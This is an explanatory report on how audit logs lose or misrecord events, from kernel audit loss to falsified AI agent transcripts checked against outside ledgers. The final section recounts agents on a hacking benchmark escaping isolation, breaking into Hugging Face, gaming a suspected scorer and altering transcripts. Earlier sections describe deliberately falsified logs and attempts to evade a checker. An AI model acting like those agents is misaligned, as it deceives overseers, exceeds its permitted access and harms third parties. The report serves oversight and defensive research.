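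Suppose, for illustration, that the queue holds B = 10,000 events and the daemon writes w = 20,000 per second. If programs produce p events per second, with p greater than w, an empty queue fills after B/(p − w) seconds. After that, a share (p − w)/p of new events is lost, because the queue has room only for as many as the daemon removes.

| Events produced per second | Time until the queue is full | Share lost afterwards |
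|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | Never | None |
| 25,000 | 2 seconds | 20% |
| 30,000 | 1 second | 33% |
| 200,000 | 0.06 seconds | 90% |

A burst of 30,000 events per second loses no events if it ends after 0.8 seconds, because the daemon can then work through the backlog. Doubling the queue would allow the burst to last two seconds without loss, but it wouldn't change the share lost after that. A longer queue also delays the log, since the last of 10,000 waiting events reaches the file half a second after it happened.

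When one program overloads the audit log, the log loses other programs' records too. If it loses 90% of records and each loss is independent, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that it misses all five system calls made by a quiet program. Real losses tend to come in runs, which makes this more likely.

Ordinary work can make a kernel audit log lose events. *Ellipsis* (2022) ran a small drone's flight-control task 100,000 times at each of four speeds. Linux Audit lost events at every speed above 100 cycles per second, even though its queue could hold 50,000 events. Running the task more slowly would have prevented the losses but could have made the drone less stable.

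### When one busy process hides another

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, studied what happens when one process produces far more events than the rest, which it can do without administrator privileges. They tested three widely used logging systems: Linux Audit, Sysdig and LTTng. Each uses a single thread to collect events from every process and drops those it can't handle. The tests ran on physical and virtual machines with one to 32 processor cores. NoDrop, in the last row, is the researchers' own system.

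| System | Events lost, 1 core | Events lost, 32 cores | Events lost, 32 cores and the largest buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 31–33% | 98.5–98.9% | 86–88% |
| LTTng | None | 60–72% | 50–52% |
| Linux Audit | Nearly all | Nearly all | Over 99% |
| NoDrop | None | None | Not tested |

Machines with more cores can produce events faster, but the collector still has only one thread. Larger buffers helped less than their size might suggest, as expected from the arithmetic above. Sysdig's largest buffer took 768 MB of memory per core and still lost most events on the 32-core machines. Enlarging the buffer from 8 MB to that size also cut the machine's maximum event rate by 35%.

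The researchers then tested whether the loss could hide an intrusion. They put two websites belonging to different customers on one server, overloaded the logging system through one site and broke into the other. An attempt counted as successful only if the log contained nothing about the intruder's connection. They made 120 attempts against each logging system. All of them succeeded against Sysdig and Linux Audit, and 107 succeeded against LTTng.

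Giving each site its own processor quota hardly helped. Sysdig's figure fell to 115 and the other two stayed the same, because the busy site remained within its quota. The collector did the extra work, and it handled both sites' events together.

A logging system can avoid dropping events by taking as much processor time as it needs, but that leaves less for other programs. To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues built two versions of Sysdig designed to keep every event. One ran a collector on each core, a design borrowed from the CamFlow system, and the other paused any process whose buffer was full. With quotas in place, the quiet site lost up to 55.6% of its performance under the first version and 83.7% under the second. It also lost up to 40.1% under ordinary Sysdig, so dropping events didn't fully protect other programs.

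### Making each process pay for its own log

Jiang and colleagues argue that the fault comes from processes sharing a collector. The operating system divides processor time among processes, but a shared collector lets one process use time allotted to others.

NoDrop gives each thread (a single line of execution within a program) its own buffer. When the buffer is full, NoDrop pauses the thread and runs a small piece of code inside it to process the waiting events. This code uses the thread's own share of processor time, and the thread resumes once its buffer is empty. A busy process therefore slows itself down and can't push another process's events out of the log. NoDrop lost no events in any configuration, and all 120 attempts to hide an intrusion failed, with or without quotas.

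With NoDrop, programs had on average 6.58% more overhead than on Linux without logging and 6.30% less than with Sysdig. Some results were worse than the average. On the 32-core machines, Postmark, a single-threaded test that handles many small files, had 19–21% overhead with NoDrop and 9–14% with Sysdig, which could run on a spare core.

NoDrop claims to lose no events, but it doesn't always keep all the data in them. Like Sysdig, it cuts off any argument longer than 80 bytes, so a complete list of calls may still lack part of what a program read or wrote. NoDrop's processing code also sits in the memory of the process it records. To protect this code, NoDrop places it at a random address and uses a processor feature to block access from the rest of the program. A shared collector doesn't need this protection because it runs as a separate process.

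Jiang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew which logging system was installed, so the actor in these tests had both a motive and knowledge of the gap. They report no real attack of this kind, by an AI agent or anyone else. An agent that can run commands could overload a log deliberately, or by accident while compiling a large project. As with AgentSight, the agent normally couldn't check the record afterwards.

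The problem has persisted since the 2023 paper. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) tested tools that record how processes and files affect one another. The study generated a known number of events, such as 50,000 new processes, and counted how many each tool recorded. The four tools that built a graph of these relationships lost 90–100% of events in most workloads. A fifth, eAudit, was efficient and avoided loss, but it did not build a graph.

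### HardLog and OmniLog

Delay can be dangerous even when the queue never overflows. An intruder who takes over the operating system can erase log entries that are still in memory, and logging systems often keep them there for tens of seconds. HardLog and OmniLog try to move entries out of the intruder's reach sooner.

*HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado) describes a separate device, built for about $120, that accepts new log entries from the computer but lets only a remote administrator delete old ones. HardLog treats 11 system calls as critical, mostly those that start programs or change permissions. Before one of these can run, HardLog sends its entry and everything else in the buffer to the device. Another 33 calls, such as those that open files, can run immediately, and HardLog sends their entries within a fixed time.

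The longest delay before HardLog finishes sending a log entry depends on the buffer's size. An entry may arrive just after HardLog has started sending a full buffer, so it waits for that transfer and then for its own. The longest delay is therefore 2t + c, where t is the time to send a full buffer and c is a small allowance for freeing other resources. With a 1 MB buffer, t was about 6 milliseconds, and the delay stayed below 15 milliseconds in 1,000 runs under heavy load. A 10 MB buffer raised the maximum to 83 milliseconds. HardLog slowed a set of ordinary programs by an average of 6.3%.

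Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, thought this was still too slow. The group included all three of HardLog's designers. The earlier HardLog paper had argued that real attacks often take hundreds of milliseconds, but a simple attack on the group's newer machine took about five milliseconds.

They also compared seven sets of logging rules with the code of 164 public attacks on operating-system kernels, and found that most sets select too few events. The best set covered an average of 15.4% of an attack's system calls, and five of the seven covered none for more than 40% of the attacks. Nobody had designed these attacks to avoid logging. An event that the rules leave out never enters the queue, so even a perfectly reliable logger would miss it.

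OmniLog, the group's own system, logs every system call. The kernel writes a short entry, and a more privileged layer beneath the operating system copies it into protected memory before the call can run. The entry goes to a protected drive later. Copying within memory is much faster than sending data to a device, and OmniLog's entries were about a fifth the size of Linux Audit's.

| System | Mean slowdown | When an entry is safe from an intruder | When its buffers are full |
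|---|---|---|---|
| NoDrop | 6.58% | Not part of the design | The thread that filled its buffer processes the events |
| HardLog | 6.3% | Before a critical call runs, otherwise within 15 ms | Programs making logged calls wait |
| OmniLog | 3.2% (Arm), 3.6% (x86) | Before any system call runs | Programs on the affected core wait |

The slowdowns come from different machines and programs, so they can't be used to rank the three designs. OmniLog's is the most surprising, because Linux Audit slowed the same programs by about 29% when it logged every call. Programs that make very frequent calls fare worse than average. For the database program SQLite, OmniLog's log was over 500 times as large as one made under a common set of research rules, but for two other programs OmniLog's log was smaller.

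HardLog and OmniLog protect entries from a later break-in, which NoDrop isn't designed to do. But they don't count the work of logging an event against the process that caused it, as NoDrop does. HardLog's buffer is shared, so a busy process could in principle make others wait. The quiet site lost 83.7% of its performance under a version of Sysdig that used HardLog's method of pausing. That result doesn't measure HardLog itself, but it suggests that preventing loss without isolating processes can leave a machine easy to stall.

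### Losses in an agent's own ledger

The log that an agent's harness keeps can lose entries at much lower loads. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this in a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. The system records each decision, execution and result in a ledger, a text file with one entry per line. The ledger was complete when the system ran test cases one at a time.

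When several processes wrote to the ledger at once, it lost 9.66% of entries with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight, and 12 lines were left broken. This happened because the processes interfered with one another's writes, not because a queue overflowed. The same could happen to any team of agents that shares a simple log file.

Jing fixed the fault by making each process lock the file, write its entry in one operation and force it to disk before releasing the lock. The ledger then lost no entries with up to eight writers, in five repetitions at each number of writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

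The ledger also became slower to read as it grew, and the system has to check it before allowing some actions. At 50,000 lines, finding a recent approval took about 164 milliseconds. Reading the file backwards cut this to 0.83 milliseconds, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines within a month or two. In a longer test with mixed work, reading backwards made lookups of very old approvals about 30% slower, and Jing notes that someone could exploit this to slow the system down.

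### Dropping, delaying or stopping

When events arrive faster than Linux Audit can store them, an administrator can have it drop some, make programs wait or stop the machine. *audit_set_backlog_wait_time(3)* (Grubb, 2014) describes a setting that makes the kernel wait, by default for 60 seconds, so that the daemon can empty the queue. If the kernel can't proceed, it can skip the entry silently, send a message to the general system log (the default) or halt the machine, according to Grubb's *audit_set_failure(3)*.

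Administrators face the same decision when the disk fills. The daemon can ignore the problem, issue a warning, delete the oldest logs, stop writing or shut the computer down. A benchmark for Amazon Linux 2, reproduced by Tenable, recommends shutting down when space is nearly gone, on the grounds that the record matters more than availability in high-security settings. ATO Pathways' *Configure auditd Disk Full Action when Disk Space Is Full* notes that availability matters more for certain systems. The daemon's manual advises against shutting down at the first low-space warning, because doing so prevents administrators from freeing space.

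Dropping records may hide an attacker's action, while delaying or stopping work lets anyone who can fill the log disrupt the machine. HardLog and OmniLog both carry that risk by design, since they stop work when their storage is full until an administrator makes room.

For AI agents, delay seems the best default, provided that only the agent that produced the events has to wait. Unlike a drone's flight control, a coding agent can usually pause for a second while its log catches up. The harness could hold the agent's next tool call until the log has stored the previous one, without stopping anything else on the machine. A program the agent has already started would still need a control like NoDrop's.

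### What a count of lost events adds

A logger that drops events can at least count how many it drops. If the count stays at zero during an agent's session, a reviewer has some reason to treat a missing entry as evidence that the action didn't happen. The log can't support that conclusion if the count rises by 5,000 during the session.

A counter can also reveal losses that trigger no warning. In *Lost events during boot*, a message to the Linux Audit mailing list, a user reported that the kernel's counter showed 73 lost events on a machine that had just started. The system log contained no message about them, even though the kernel was set to report losses. The queue had room for 8,192 events and the log contained only 644, so an ordinary overflow didn't seem to explain the loss.

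The total number of lost events doesn't show which process they came from or what they contained. Numbering events before they enter the queue would narrow this down, because a jump from 700 to 900 would show where 199 events are missing. Neither method detects actions that the audit rules never selected or that the log's writer left out.

Some losses also happen after the logger has finished counting. Jing's system silently skipped broken lines when it read the ledger, so only a separate check would reveal them. An owner can test the whole path using the method of the 2026 telemetry study, by performing a known number of harmless actions while the machine is busy and counting how many reach the stored log.

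## Agent logs checked against an outside record

A log can lack entries even when the machine isn't busy, if the program writing it omits them. Dai and colleagues found a case in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects them and prompts the model to send a single call, but it logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Over 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9.0%) were missing from the log. Of these, 21 were sent in replies with several calls, and 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The researchers couldn't explain the other two.

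SWE-agent had refused at least 35 of the missing calls, so those had no effect on the machine. A reviewer would still need them to see everything the agent had tried to do, but the remaining entries showed no visible gap. The model received each refusal, so the agent could learn that its call had failed. The researchers report no sign that any agent knew the log was incomplete or took advantage of it.

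The study Hearsay compares three ways to check an agent's log afterwards. The harness can seal it, a person or model can read it closely, or someone can compare it with a second record made outside the harness.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The usual way to seal a log is with a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, even a small change to the text gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

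*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log built as a hash chain, in which each entry stores the hash of the entry before it. The logger computes each new hash from the entry's content and the previous hash. The first entry uses a fixed value, GENESIS, as its previous hash. To check the log, a verifier recomputes the hashes from the beginning and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

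Suppose an agent reads a report, deletes a backup and sends a summary. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the report | GENESIS | 4f |
| 2 | Deleted the backup | 4f | a9 |
| 3 | Sent the summary | a9 | 72 |

Someone later changes entry 2 to "Copied the backup". The verifier computes d3 for the new text, which doesn't match the stored a9. If the editor replaces a9 with d3, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still gives a9 as the previous hash. The editor can recompute entry 3 as well, but then the log no longer ends in 72, and anyone who saved that hash can tell the log has changed.

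Suppose the agent also emailed out a customer list just before it sent the summary, and the harness never logged the email. Entry 3 still follows entry 2, and the log still ends in 72. Every entry verifies, and the last hash matches any copy saved elsewhere. An agent that never sent the email would have left the same log. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the harness numbers only the actions it logs.

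Even detecting edits requires the saved copy of the last hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, notes that someone with enough access could rewrite the whole log and recompute every hash. Only a copy held outside the system would reveal this.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much each layer of protection adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last event because no later entry depended on it. Hashing the events in batches as well exposed all of the changes. They also made a second, internally consistent version of the log, which they could detect only by comparing it with batch hashes published earlier on a public blockchain. The full system took about 48 microseconds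 per event, and they estimated that publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30.

This strongly protects events that reach the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness an "explicit non-goal" because an action that bypasses their gateway never becomes an event. Their recorder can detect a missing batch, but not an event withheld from a batch before the batch was sealed.

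The method has had this limit from the start. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) promised to protect only the entries written before an attacker took over the logging machine. Kelsey later warned that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (message quoted in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*).

### A valid chain over 28 false logs

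Dai and colleagues tested this limit on aider, an open-source coding harness. They added a hash chain to aider's log and modified the program to falsify that log during runs. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, saying that every test had passed. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check, but comparing them with an outside ledger showed that all 28 were false. Zhao also reports this result, citing the Hearsay study.

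The chain had to verify because aider computed the hashes from the false text. The zero therefore illustrates how a chain works and is not an estimate of how often chains fail. The result matters because most harnesses offer even less than a chain. Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none whose log an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept nothing designed for such a check. The other three kept an append-only log, and one of those added a checksum that it computed itself. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard. The sample excluded Claude Code, whose source isn't public.

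*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades log integrity on four levels, from lowest to highest: no protection, append-only storage, hash chains, and digital signatures. Aider's false logs would have reached the highest level if the researchers had signed them.

### What the general proof assumes

Zhao uses a small formal model to argue that an agent's log can't establish its own completeness. In the model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party may leave actions out of its log but never records an action that didn't happen. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway, accurately records everything that passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge that record.

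An auditor applies a rule to the records to classify a claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it never classifies a false claim as supported or a true one as contradicted. Suppose the claim is that a person approved every email the agent sent, and every email in the log was approved. An unlogged, unapproved email would leave the log unchanged, so a rule based only on the log must give the same verdict whether or not the agent sent one. Since "supported" would be wrong if it did and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, a sound rule must return "undecidable", even if the log has a valid hash chain.

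Disproving a claim is easier than supporting it. One delivery in the gateway's record disproves the claim if the email clearly came from the agent and a complete record of approvals contains none that covers it. To support the claim, an auditor has to account for every email.

The first assumption is generous to the audited party, since the modified aider did invent an entry. Dropping it doesn't weaken the impossibility result, because the auditor then has even more histories to rule out, but an entry in the agent's own log no longer proves that the action took place. The assumption about the independent writer matters more in practice, because the remedy depends on it. A real recorder has to parse what passes through it and can make mistakes. Zhao also presents independent coverage as necessary but not sufficient, since an action might bypass the gateway.

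### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

Reading a log closely is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 logs and gave the altered and original copies to different readers. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals as altered. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Three people read each copy, and by majority vote they flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

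Omissions were especially hard to spot. When the researchers asked Claude directly whether aider's logs were faithful, it judged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but it also wrongly judged 5 of the 13 honest logs unfaithful. It flagged all 14 logs with the invented paragraph, which mentioned a test run whose output appeared nowhere in the log.

The researchers therefore built a ledger outside the harness that records activity at two points a harness can't avoid. Every harness has to call a model, so a proxy program relays the traffic between them and records each request and reply. A harness also has to act on the machine, so the ledger lists the processes started and files changed. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest hash.

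A program then compares the ledger with the harness's log, one unit at a time. A unit is a piece of model text, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's output. The comparison runs in both directions:

- **From ledger to log.** A unit that the ledger holds and the log lacks is an omission. In the earlier example, the ledger would hold the model's request to email the customer list.
- **From log to ledger.** A unit in the log that never appeared in the ledger is an invention, or a genuine unit that somebody changed.

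*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a similar comparison using effects instead of traffic. The method compares a chosen set of files before and after a run and lists the changes, D. It also lists the irreversible actions that the log records as successful, S. The log passes only if D and S contain the same operations on the same targets, the same number of times. It fails if a change was not logged, or if a logged change never happened or affected the wrong file. This method doesn't require anyone to interpret model traffic, but it covers only the chosen files, and a change that the agent reversed before the end of the run would not appear in D.

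### Results from five harnesses

Dai and colleagues tested aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent on 14 programming tasks, limiting each run to seven minutes. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers repeated the tasks with models from three companies, then removed, rewrote or invented one unit in copies of the logs.

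| Runs | Alterations found | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, five harnesses; checker could also use the original log | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses; each log checked alone | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named in advance |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses; all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, cline and opencode; same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

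(The last column covers the comparison from log to ledger.)

The GPT-5.5 results are the most convincing because the researchers couldn't adjust the rules to fit logs that didn't exist yet. They also tested whether the checker avoided false alarms only because it rarely reported anything. When they compared 199 clean logs with ledgers from different tasks, the checker flagged all 199.

The ledger-to-log comparison also flagged omissions in 15 of the first 84 clean logs from GPT-5.5. All of them were tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped. The researchers compared 365 unaltered logs with a ledger and judged that 33 would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. The fault may therefore be uncommon in other harnesses, though five harnesses and short tasks are a narrow basis for an estimate.

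Running the ledger adds little overhead. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs to store only 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks, but the researchers' version stored 2.78 times as much because it saved repeated copies of logs that the harnesses kept rewriting.

### What the exemptions hide

A harness legitimately writes some text that never passes between it and the model. The most common example is the output of the last tool call, which the harness has no reason to send to the model once the run is over. The checker would flag this text as invented, so the researchers wrote seven kinds of exemption, defined by a unit's position and structure and never by its wording. They had named only three before reading the DeepSeek logs. Most of the 37 false alarms in that test came from final tool outputs in formats that those three didn't cover.

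The checker also ignores any real change that falls under an exemption. One of the two alterations missed in the 84-run test turned "FAILED" into "PASSED" in a final tool output. The ledger had recorded only whether the process ended with an error, and this comparison didn't use that information.

The researchers also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents, and asked it to add an entry that the checker would miss. The checker caught all 65 attempts with newly written text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine passage, because the rule only tested whether the text had appeared anywhere in the traffic. A stricter rule, written after the first round, caught all 50 attempts in the second, but it raised two false alarms in 21 clean cline logs, where the original rule had raised none. The attacking model had far more information than an agent would normally have about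 a ledger kept out of its reach.

### The recorder has to parse too

The ledger's software had parsing gaps. DeepSeek sometimes sent cline tool arguments in malformed JSON, the text format used for tool calls. Cline repaired the arguments and used them, but the ledger's parser rejected and dropped them. This was accidental, but it counts as an evasion in the terms of the 1998 tests because the monitor rejected input that the endpoint accepted. It affected five calls in the DeepSeek logs, and the researchers exempted such calls from the comparison.

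The checker also ignored units shorter than 20 characters, including some complete shell commands, even though a command that short can have serious consequences. In one run, both programs that wrote the ledger crashed on a log containing 4.5 million null characters. The researchers fixed the programs and rebuilt that run's chain from files on disk.

The researchers' preregistered scoring script also misread one log, finding only three of eight omissions. Opencode stores its log in a database, and the exported text escapes special characters twice, which the script couldn't decode. After the researchers decoded the export properly, the same comparison found all eight. The 52 of 56 in the table includes this correction.

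These faults are easier to manage than those of a passive network detector. The proxy handles every message between harness and model, so it doesn't have to infer which ones arrived, and its owner can keep the original bytes and parse them again after fixing a bug. A difference between the two records also shows the owner where to look for a fault, unless an exemption covers that difference.

### Actions that bypass the recorder

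An outside record captures only the calls that reach its recorder. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) compares three ways to attach a recorder: subscribing to events from the harness, reading the harness's transcript, or placing a proxy in the path of its calls.

For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a closed network whose only exit was the proxy. In the first 84 runs, no connection succeeded by any other route. Without this confinement, a harness or a program started by the agent could contact a model or another server directly, and the traffic ledger would not record the connection.

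A record of traffic alone can also contain false results. In another experiment, the researchers intercepted failing test results from mini-swe-agent and changed them to passes before they reached the model or the log. The next request to the model included the false result, so it entered the ledger too. But the ledger's list of processes showed that the test program had ended with an error code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs with a failure to hide. The process list raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

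*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for systems with several agents, places recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegated tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a deleted entry leaves a gap in the sequence. An action that passes through none of these points is never numbered, so the sequence doesn't show that it is missing.

Adding recorders improves coverage, but the new source may not be independent. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of actions that exceed an agent's task, first used a recorder for shell commands, such as those that delete files. It then added the event stream that each agent product publishes. This stream can reveal actions that don't use the shell, but the product is reporting on its own behaviour, so an omission could go unnoticed.

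The ledger's owner could also falsify it. Dai and colleagues checked for this by retrieving the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from the 84 confined runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. For cline and opencode, which receive replies as a continuous stream, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. An auditor who doesn't trust the ledger's owner would have no outside copy of the rest. The provider also has no record of what the agent's programs did on the machine.

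## The OpenAI agents of July 2026 and their transcripts

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents had a reason to falsify their transcripts, and some succeeded on a small scale. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found each other through a shared internal service, which they used as a message board. Around 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into part of its production systems.

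Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of an OpenAI model, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

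### A check that OpenAI never ran

An ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and within hours the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right flag without breaking in.

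The agents concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would read each transcript as well as check the flag, and would fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned", because the transcript would show the flag too early. Changing what the transcript showed therefore seemed to the agents to be worth a lot of effort.

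As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never included this check, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag. The agents showed strategic awareness by suspecting a monitor and planning around it, but the monitor didn't exist.

The mistaken belief still had serious effects. Learning how the scorer worked seems to have been the main reason for attacking Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 wanted task solutions or other agents' transcripts, and it judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

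The agents apparently expected the scorer to read their actions but not their reasoning. A search of the transcripts found no agent planning to disguise its reasoning to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. This helped the investigators, because the agents often stated openly in their reasoning what they wanted to hide.

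### Whom the agents meant to deceive

At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in altering their transcripts, according to a classifier that used a narrow definition. Earlier estimates that included other kinds of tampering with the scorer were around 50%. In every case the investigators saw, the stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people. About 7% of the transcripts recorded some tool calls that did not match what ran, and all the cases found were small tests.

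These percentages describe an unusual group, because OpenAI had selected nearly all the transcripts for signs that the agents were involved in the attack, such as use of the message board. Twenty per cent of about 1,300 transcripts is roughly 260 agents, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Nobody has published a figure for the rest, so 20% isn't an estimate for agents in general.

Agents very rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by people. The clearest examples concerned Hugging Face, where some agents gave malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions. Agents reasoned much more often about avoiding automated security checks at both companies, usually because a check was blocking their next step, whereas a person who might read the transcript later would not block it.

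It is also unlikely that many of these agents had a hidden plan to deceive people, because they discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning and on the board. But a transcript altered to fool a scorer will mislead a human reviewer just as badly, even if the agent had no such plan. No agent reported the others' behaviour to a person, though between three and six briefly considered it.

As with aider's false logs, a hash chain wouldn't have exposed the mismatched tool calls. Many agents also wanted to remove earlier entries, but the investigators found no case where one succeeded. Some agents edited or deleted log files they could reach, but a separate mechanism produced the transcripts the investigators read. Several agents correctly concluded that the files they could reach were not the record that mattered.

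An agent could see whether a small test had worked, but its run ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't find out whether a scorer would accept the altered transcript. The message board partly made up for this. Some agents agreed to risk failing their own tasks to collect information about the scoring for others. Together they learned a little about how the scoring ran, but they had found no general way to get past it by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended.

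### Tracing messages to transcripts

The investigators had two records of the same events, the transcripts and a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files. Every message on the board should match an action in some agent's transcript. If a message has no match, all or part of a transcript is missing.

This comparison showed that much of the evidence was missing. By their second visit, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They randomly sampled 100 messages, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and could find the author of only three of those 15. OpenAI then tested about 300 messages on the attack and traced a quarter of them. It concluded that those transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and it supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple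 search for agents that had used the board.

The investigators repeated the test on the larger set with 100 messages sent between 7 and 13 July:

| Result of the search | Messages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that sent the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

From this they concluded that the agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity in that period. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%, so the sample alone doesn't quite support "well over". They also estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

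Most of the transcripts were incomplete. Some ended too early, and in others a reset of the agent's environment had erased recent work from both the transcript and the agent's memory. One agent noticed messages on the board that it had written but could not remember sending. By a separate estimate, 3–4% of activity was lost to resets, which is consistent with the tracing results.

The test measures completeness, not accuracy, since a transcript can contain a matching message and still be false elsewhere. It also misses agents that never wrote on the board. OpenAI estimated that the copied section held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through that internal service, but agents also exchanged some files through outside websites.

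The board was also a weaker second record than the ledger that Dai and colleagues kept outside the harness, because the agents could write to the board and tried to change it. The investigators saw no successful edit or deletion, but OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after other agents had gained administrator access to the service. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

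### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. To work out the order of the agents' actions, the investigators looked for places where an agent had happened to receive the real time, for example in a reply from a website. They then estimated the times in between by assuming that every step took equally long. If an agent saw 10:00 and, 20 steps later, 10:10, they would place the tenth step at 10:05.

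They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to occur in clusters, so the test gives little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without one. OpenAI also supplied the correct times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

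The timing information is good enough to reconstruct how the attack developed over several days. It is not precise enough to show which of two agents acted first when they were seconds apart, and for some stretches the order could be wrong by hours. The known times came from tool outputs, which some agents had shown they could falsify. The investigators' software rejected times that conflicted with the order of the transcript, which would catch a large change but not necessarily a small one.

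### AI analysts and their mistakes

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), so three investigators could read only selected passages. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search the rest, often with one copy of the model directing many others. The searches produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

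The AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a misleading description, the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

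An early search for deception missed all the mismatched tool calls. The investigators found them only on their third visit, while following up the results of a similar search, so a report written after the first visit would have omitted the problem. They then ran a new search specifically for altered transcripts. It led them to 96 transcripts, but they found several cases that it had missed, so the true share is probably higher than 7%.

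GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice of independent analyst because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on it. The others ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of an analyst lying, but they aren't confident they would have detected one. Using another company's model would have reduced this worry, but not the ordinary mistakes.

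They also can't rule out more skilful falsification, since a good enough alteration would leave no trace. They argue that such a jump in skill is unlikely, because agents would probably have made some intermediate attempts first, and the investigators found none. This argument is reasonable for the days they studied but weaker for the following week, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, because the investigation didn't cover that week.

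### Impossible tasks and large budgets

OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide. A good deal supports this description. An agent with a solvable task has less reason to cheat, and one with a small budget soon has to stop. Some of these agents could run for days, and the board let them divide work that none could have finished alone. OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards, because the tests were meant to measure the models' full hacking ability.

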